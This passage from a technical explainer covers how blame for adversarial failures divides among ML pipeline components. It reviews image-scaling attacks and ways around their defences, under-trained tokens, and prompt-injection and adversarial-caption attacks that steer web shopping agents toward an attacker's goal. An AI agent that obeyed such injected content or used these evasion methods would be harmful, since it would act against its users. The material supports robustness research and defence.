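But the attack is useful only if people don't notice the hidden photo, so they also showed the altered photos to 36 people. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most of the hidden photos went unnoticed once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the participants always spotted them. The researchers inspected the attacks on area scaling themselves and could see parts of the hidden photo in every one. The swap therefore shows how much the resizer contributes to the vulnerability only if an attack must stay within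 a limit on visible changes to count as a success. Without that limit, the engineers would conclude that the resizer hardly matters.

The comparison also narrows the fault to the kernel width. Pillow's nearest-neighbour scaling, which has a fixed kernel width of 1, was still vulnerable, so switching libraries is not enough. The evidence is unusually strong because Quiring and colleagues could predict from the source code which scaling methods would resist the attack, which nobody can do for a neural network.

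Stopping the attack doesn't always restore the original prediction. When area scaling shrinks a photo made to fool another resizer, faint traces of the hidden picture remain, and the classifier sometimes gives a label that is neither the attacker's nor the original. Quiring and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that replaces each pixel the resizer would read with the median of its neighbours. The filter restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attack images.

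### Attacks on the resizer and classifier together

A user of the photo service can fool the classifier with the usual small perturbation instead of hiding a whole banana, and the resizer can help to conceal the perturbation. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested this combination with HopSkipJump, the attack that needs only the system's final label. They adapted its search to concentrate changes on the pixels that most affect the resizer's output. The table gives results for ImageNet photos that the system shrank to a third of their width, with the same limits on queries and perturbation size throughout.

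| System | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | Ordinary | 53% |
| Resizer and classifier | Ordinary | 60% |
| Resizer and classifier | Adapted to the resizer | 90% |
| Median filter, resizer and classifier | Adapted to the resizer only | 34% |
| Median filter, resizer and classifier | Adapted to the resizer and filter | 67% |

Against an attack adapted to it, the median filter contributes only 23 points, and the whole system is still easier to fool than the classifier alone. An engineer who stopped at the fourth row would credit the filter with 56 points (90 − 34).

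The median filter stops image-scaling attacks because they have to change pixels by large amounts. Suppose five neighbouring pixels have values of 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108, so the median is 104. An attacker who wants to lower the median to 20 has to change three of them by at least 80 each, but can raise it to 106 by changing only the 104 by 2. A small adversarial perturbation needs only changes of that size, so a filter that stops one attack on the resizer may still let another through.

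Gao and colleagues bypassed four of the five published defences they tried. The exception was a filter that replaces pixels with randomly chosen neighbours. On average, this filter gives every pixel equal weight, as area scaling does.

The blame doesn't divide cleanly here. The attack exploits the classifier's sensitivity to small changes, and the resizer lets the attacker conceal those changes in a few pixels. This is an interaction, and its size depends on how the engineers measure the budget. Gao and colleagues divide the L2 distance by the scaling ratio, because an even change to every pixel has an L2 distance that grows with the width of the photo. On photos of faces, their attack needed these distances:

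| Width of the upload | Distance divided by the ratio | Distance before division |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels (no resizing) | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 672 pixels | 1.17 | 3.51 |
| 1,120 pixels | 0.70 | 3.50 |

The total change is nearly the same in every row, but it is a smaller fraction of a larger photo. The resizer therefore looks like a serious weakness if the budget is relative to the size of the photo, but seems to add almost nothing if the budget is a fixed total. Gao and colleagues also expect the resizer not to help the attacker under the L∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel. An engineer who reports the resizer's share has to state the norm and the photo size.

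### Preprocessing and black-box estimates

The ordinary attack did slightly better against Gao and colleagues' whole system than against the classifier alone. In other tests, preprocessing made such attacks look far weaker than they could be. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet behind different preprocessing stages. The table gives the average L2 distance at which HopSkipJump changed the label, without dividing by the scaling ratio. A larger distance makes the system look more robust.

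| Stage before the classifier | Ordinary attack | Attack adapted to the stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour scaling, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear scaling, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Nearest-neighbour scaling from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side discards about 95% of a photo's pixels. An ordinary black-box attack tries random changes to all the pixels, so most of what it changes is discarded. An attack adapted to resizing or cropping first shrinks or crops the photo and searches for an adversarial version of the small picture. It then computes the smallest change to the large photo that would produce this version after resizing or cropping.

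Bilinear scaling appears to make the system seven times as robust when tested with the ordinary attack, but only 1.7 times as robust when tested with the adapted attack. Some of that remaining gain is probably real, because bilinear scaling combines several pixels and the attacker has to change more of them.

JPEG compression appears to help against the ordinary attack, which needs a larger change with compression than without it. The adapted attack, however, needs a smaller change with compression. This may be because compression rounds values, so a tiny change that pushes a value over a rounding threshold has a much larger effect on the output.

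In two cases that Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, the ordinary version of another black-box attack stopped improving after about 10,000 queries and never caught up with the adapted version, so running it for longer didn't help.

The service can't rely on keeping its resizer secret either. Sitawarin and colleagues first find two images that differ by one brightness step in one pixel but get different labels. Almost any further change that reaches the classifier is likely to alter one of these labels. They then guess a preprocessing method and change the images in ways that this method would erase completely. If the labels stay the same through enough such changes, the guess is probably right. On public models, they identified common resizing settings in about 49 queries on average. These settings therefore don't meet Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a secret that a defender may keep.

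### Under-trained tokens

In language models, the tokeniser does the preprocessing by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary before training the model, often from different text. The vocabulary may therefore contain tokens that almost never appear in the model's training data, and such tokens can make the model produce nonsense. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space.

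In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) find such tokens from the model's weights. A model represents each token by a list of numbers adjusted during training. In many models, the numbers for a token that never occurs in the training text stay close to zero or shrink towards it, so Land and Bartolo look for tokens whose numbers are small. Where a model uses the same lists for input and output, they instead compare each list with those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

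Several models share a tokeniser but were trained on different text, so comparing them works like an experiment that swaps the training text and keeps the tokeniser. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 tokens in each of the models below.

| Tokeniser | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
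| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 178 |

GPT-NeoX and its tokeniser were trained on the same dataset, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo uses the same tokeniser but had 178 failures. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed failure in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three share a tokeniser. The fault therefore lies in the mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text, and an engineer who inspected only one of them might find nothing wrong.

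The models also differ in size and training, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference in counts. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B only 800. Some of these tokens also come from the way tokenisers build their vocabularies. A tokeniser that merges "TheNitrome" and "Fan" into one token keeps "TheNitrome" in its vocabulary, even if it hardly ever occurs by itself.

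Developers could fix an under-trained token by removing it from the vocabulary, so that the tokeniser splits the word into more familiar pieces, or by training the model on text that contains it. If both repairs work, the tokeniser and the training data each get full credit for the failure when swapped alone, as the resizer and classifier nearly did in Case A. Land and Bartolo also suggest filtering such tokens out of the input, which might stop the failure without changing either component that caused it.

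### Component-level and system-level success

Stages after the model can also determine whether an error matters. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines three attacks that make a self-driving car's object detector miss things such as stop signs. It tests them on four detectors, each as part of a full driving system, and measures outcomes such as collisions. The rest of the system affects these outcomes because a tracker combines detections over time, a planner chooses what the car does, and the car's movement changes what the camera records next. The study finds that limitations in the existing attacks keep them from strongly affecting the whole system, and it proposes SysAdv, an attack designed for that system. A weak effect from the older attacks is therefore poor evidence that the car is safe.

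Let p be the share of approaches to a stop sign on which the attack fools the detector. The car fails to stop on a share a of those approaches and on a share b of the others. The system-level failure rate is then

p · a + (1 − p) · b.

Suppose p is 90%, a is 10% and b is 1%. The attack looks very effective in a test of the detector, but the car fails to stop on only 9.1% of approaches. A better detector that halves p would lower this failure rate to about 5%. A better tracker that reduces a to 2% would lower it to 1.9%, although the detector would miss the sign as often as before. Both estimates assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the new component.

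A system can also fail when the component passes its test. For example, the photo service may publish a photo whose top label is still "knife." An attack's success against a component is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for its success against the system, so engineers have to measure both.

Ordinary mistakes raise the same problem. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, which simulates repairs to an image-captioning system, notes that later components can amplify or suppress an error. If a captioner first lists the objects in a photo and then writes a sentence about them, a wrong "spoon" in the list does no harm if the sentence leaves it out. Designers can correct the list by hand to estimate how much a better object detector would improve the captions before building one.

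The engineers could use the same method on adversarial photos. Suppose people accept 30 of 100 captions for such photos, and 80 after workers correct the lists of objects. A perfect object detector would then raise the acceptance rate on these photos by 50 percentage points. A real detector would probably raise it by less, because it would make mistakes that the workers didn't, and attackers could search for new photos that fool it.

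## Components of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. A shopping agent, for example, reads a web page, chooses what to click, reads the next page and continues until it has found what the user asked for. Such an agent is a pipeline with loops, because some components run many times and read each other's output. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, describe it as a graph. Each node is a component, and each arrow, or edge, shows that one component's output goes to another. They study four components:

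- The captioner describes the pictures on the page in words.
- The policy model, a large language model, reads the page and the captions and proposes the next action.
- The evaluator reviews a finished attempt and, if it judges that the attempt failed, writes advice for a second one.
- The value function scores several possible actions so that a search procedure can pick one.

Suppose a user asks the agent for the cheapest red bicycle, and a seller wants it to choose an expensive blue one. The seller can change only the photo in their own listing. Three components have contributed to the failure if the captioner misdescribes the altered photo, the policy model adds the blue bicycle to the basket, and the evaluator approves.

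### Adversarial influence on the edges

Wu and colleagues' framework, Agent Robustness Evaluation, gives each edge a weight. Let c be one output that passes along edge e, such as a caption. The adversarial influence of c, written AdvIn(c), is the tightest upper bound on the attack success rate once c has passed, provided that the attacker does not attack any later component. The weight of the edge is the average

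λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

over the outputs that the edge carries during an attack. If the environment has no randomness, AdvIn(c) is either 0 or 1. A caption counts as 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal.

In Wu and colleagues' example, 80% of captions direct the policy model towards the attacker's goal, and the model follows them half the time. The edge into the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a model that always followed the captions would achieve the goal in 80% of runs. The outgoing edge has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because only 40% of the actions can serve the attacker's goal, whatever happens later.

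A weight depends only on the components before the edge, so engineers can compute it once and reuse it when they change later components. The 0.8 is an upper bound rather than a measured effect, because it assumes a policy model that always follows the caption, and a real one might never do so. The fall from 0.8 to 0.4 could mean either that the policy model detected the deception or that it was unable to carry out the attacker's goal. In the experiments, agents that completed more ordinary tasks generally also carried out more of the attacker's goals.

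### Attacks through the captioner

Wu and colleagues wrote 200 adversarial tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with working classifieds, shopping and forum sites. Each task combines an ordinary request, a goal for the attacker and a script that checks whether the agent achieved that goal. They used only requests that the best available agent could complete without an attack, and started each run on the page with the item the attacker had altered. The success rates therefore apply to agents that have already reached the attacker's content, and don't show how often an agent would come across it.

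The attacker could alter one picture, which covered less than 5% of the page, with an L∞ budget of 16/256. An attack on a captioner with public weights made 92% of the captions adversarial. The agent, which used GPT-4o as its policy model, achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, so it followed roughly a third of the adversarial captions. Changing the source of the captions changed both figures.

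| Source of captions | Adversarial captions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Separate captioner with public weights | 92% | 31% |
| The agent's own language model | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | – | 10% |

The attacker's knowledge changed along with the captioner. In the last two rows the attacker had no access to the weights, so Wu and colleagues built the perturbations on other image models and relied on transfer. Some of the fall from 31% to 10% therefore comes from keeping the weights secret.

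Attack success also depended on the policy model, reaching 67% with GPT-4V, an earlier model than GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o resisted attacks better because its developer had trained it to give some instructions priority over others, but the two models differ in many other ways. Both models are now old, and these rates describe agents from 2024.

### Adding an evaluator or a value function

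In the next experiments, Wu and colleagues kept GPT-4o and the captioner and added either an evaluator or a value function. They gave each component either a clean or an adversarial caption.

| Components that receive adversarial captions | Agent with an evaluator | Agent with a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 25% | 26% |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |
| Both | 36% | 38% |

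Without either addition, attack success was 31%. An evaluator given clean captions therefore makes the agent safer. One given adversarial captions seems to make it less safe, but the evidence for this is weaker because the difference between 31% and 36% is only ten tasks out of 200.

The edge weights show how the evaluator's effect changed direction. In 18% of tasks with clean captions, the evaluator accepted a first attempt that served the attacker, and second attempts added another 7 percentage points. With adversarial captions, it accepted such attempts in 21% of tasks. In a further 6%, it wrote advice that steered the policy model towards the attacker's goal, sometimes after rejecting a sound attempt.

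The value function fails in a similar way. The search considers several actions, including some that the policy model would rarely choose by itself, and a misled value function can give a harmful action the highest score.

The Shapley method divides the 36% between the policy model and the evaluator. If attack success is zero when both receive clean captions, the shares are

policy model: [25 + (36 − 8)]/2 = 26.5 points,

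evaluator: [8 + (36 − 25)]/2 = 9.5 points.

The same calculation for the other agent gives 28 points to the policy model and 10 to the value function. Both calculations assume that an agent never meets an attacker's goal by mistake, which is plausible because Wu and colleagues gave the attacker's goals different success criteria from the user's. If it happened in 2% of tasks, each share would fall by one point, to 25.5 and 8.5 for the agent with an evaluator.

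Wu and colleagues varied which components received adversarial captions but left the components themselves unchanged. The policy model's share of 26.5 points therefore measures the benefit of keeping those captions away from it, averaged over the two orders, and doesn't predict what a better policy model would achieve. Similarly, the evaluator's share of 9.5 points doesn't predict the effect of removing the evaluator, which would lower success by 5 points, from 36% to 31%.

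The calculation also leaves out the captioner, which wrote every adversarial caption. Suppose a better captioner would bring attack success to zero. Adding the captioner as a third component changes the shares to 17.5 points for the captioner, 13.5 for the policy model and 5 for the evaluator, even though the experiment and the success rates are the same as before. An engineer who saw only the first calculation might try to protect the policy model, when replacing the captioner would remove all 36 points.

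In one of Wu and colleagues' defences, the agent captions each picture separately with its own language model, compares the caption with the text on the page, and discards text that doesn't match. This reduced the success rate of the original captioner attack to almost zero. But an attacker could target the new captions instead, and attacks in the earlier experiment had made 38% of such captions adversarial. Wu and colleagues use this figure as an upper bound on the success rate of their transfer attack against the defended agent. The actual rate could be much lower, but the bound shows that the near-zero result may not hold when an attacker targets the new captions.

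### Testing the language model by itself

An agent's backbone is the language model it calls at each step. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, test the backbone without running the rest of the agent. They can do this because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the text it receives contains everything that can affect its next output. They record that text at one moment in an agent's work, insert an attack and score the model's reply from 0 to 1. They call the recorded moment, together with the attacker's goal and the scoring rule, a threat snapshot.

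They wrote snapshots for ten agents, each with three levels of defence, and turned them into a game. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks against seven models, and 10,935 succeeded. The researchers kept 210 that worked best on average across the seven models, then ran each one five times on 34 models. A model's vulnerability score is its average over all snapshots, attacks and repetitions.

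Most models became more secure when they reasoned before answering, but the very smallest became less secure. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones from the same family. Closed models generally did better than those with public weights, but Bazinska and colleagues point out that providers usually add their own safeguards to closed models, so the comparison is between whole systems and bare models.

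The test replays the same 210 attacks on every model, and nobody had adapted them to the 27 models that were not in the game. Scores depend heavily on the strength of the attacks. The selected attacks averaged 0.56 across the seven models, compared with 0.18 for the weaker set that the researchers released publicly.

A snapshot also starts with the attack already in the model's input. Bazinska and colleagues accept that it can't show how often a poisoned document would reach the model, or what the agent would do after the first bad output. They argue that a model that is weak in a single step will also be weak over many steps. That is reasonable for the model, but the rest of the agent can make an attack more or less likely to succeed. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* that web agents are easier to attack than the same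 safety-trained models used alone.

*SecureGARD* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It adds a layer of explicit rules governing how an agent uses its tools. The paper tested five backbone models with the same rules and attacks. The observed attack success rate was 0% with every model, while one measure of task completion ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%. The paper infers that the security comes mainly from the rules, not from the model's ability to recognise an attack.

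Swapping the models shows only that the choice among these five made no visible difference while the rules were in place. The result would be the same if all five models could resist these attacks without the rules. To show that the rules stopped the attacks, the developers would have to remove them and test each model again. The models might also differ under a stronger attack adapted to the rules, even though the attack success rate was 0% for all five in this test.

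### Automated failure attribution

An agent's log can run to more than a hundred steps, so developers would like a language model to read it and identify the component at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works on 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

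Their definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The action at step t is a decisive error if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one gets the blame. Under this definition, the steps before t stay unchanged, but the later ones are also corrected. The correction at step t can therefore get credit for later improvements that the real agents would not have made.

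The experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the step results were hardly better than chance.

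Zhang and colleagues found the methods more useful in aggregate. For one system with many logged failures, every method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. This is limited evidence, because a method that always selected the same agent could also pass if that agent was the right one.

Part of the difficulty is that these logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete records. An automated investigator that could search those records named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. When the investigator could re-run the system from a suspected step, its results were only slightly better than with the full records, at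 66.7% and 33.3%.

The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable because the studies use different rules to assign blame. In the bicycle example, Zhang and colleagues would blame the captioner, which made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame the point at which the system misses its last chance to recover, so they would blame the evaluator if its job includes checking captions. Even a single rule can be hard to apply to a long session. *DoVer* (2025) notes that an agent may abandon one plan and fail again with another, which leaves two errors and no single step to blame.

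### Benchmarks with injected errors

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' judgement by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs produced this way. Its developers took successful runs, injected one error into each and kept only those that then failed, so they know which step changed the outcome, much as in a swap experiment.

The injection can leave other traces, however. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step in isolation. For two of the systems in the dataset, it found the faulty step in 100% and 95.2% of runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% on the first system. Finding the faulty step in that system's runs evidently did not require working out what had gone wrong.

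In that system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the dataset's labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, because the models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped. The three larger models, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points in tests of this kind.

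Another dataset made it possible to compare injected errors with failures that agents had produced on their own. The word-based classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Most of the natural failures came from different tasks than the injected ones, so the type of task may explain part of this gap. Still, a judge's score on injected errors is a poor predictor of its accuracy on an agent's own mistakes.

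### Re-running the agent

There is also a mathematical limit on what any judge can learn from a log. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) considers two equally likely causes of an agent's behaviour that produce similar observations. If the probabilities of any set of observations under the two causes differ by at most ε, every method of telling the causes apart is wrong at least (1 − ε)/2 of the time. With ε = 0.1, the error rate is at least 45%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the log more carefully can't lower this limit, but an experiment that changes one of the causes might.

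An adversarial instruction can also appear in the log without affecting the agent. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) includes a run in which a tool returned an injected instruction and the agent simply completed the user's task. The user's request caused the behaviour, although a reader looking for an attack might have blamed the injected instruction.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose restoring the agent at an intermediate step, changing only the suspected part of its history and letting it continue. They also propose a control in which the history is left unchanged, because a restored agent may not behave like the original. They tested this with a fixed sequence of correct actions in place of a language model, in an environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored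 five copies of each.

The copies always matched each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the current position in the random number sequence, so every copy restarted from the same wrong place. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all the copies matched the original run. The mismatch never changed the final result in their test, and they did not measure whether it would affect an agent driven by a language model.

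Chance can also make a useless repair look effective. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), DoVer accepts a repair if the agent succeeds in two of three re-runs. An agent that succeeds on 40% of fresh attempts would pass that test 35% of the time with no repair, so engineers need to compare each repair with re-running the agent without it.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses plain repetition. For each step, the method keeps the earlier actions, lets the agent choose again from that step and measures how often the run still fails. Choosing again at one step also changes everything after it, so an early step can appear important only because the agent gets many new chances. The method therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference. In the bicycle example, that would be the evaluator's step if a second review often rejected the purchase,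 or an earlier component's step if the evaluator approved it every time. The method can also compute Shapley shares for the steps.

The fault may lie outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to rule out faults in the environment and in the program that scored the run before they blame the agent. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, tries to isolate the cause of a failure before it retrains a model. Where possible, it re-runs the failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If the re-runs don't isolate one cause, it records several causes or "unknown", since retraining on a wrong diagnosis could teach the model to work around a broken tool.
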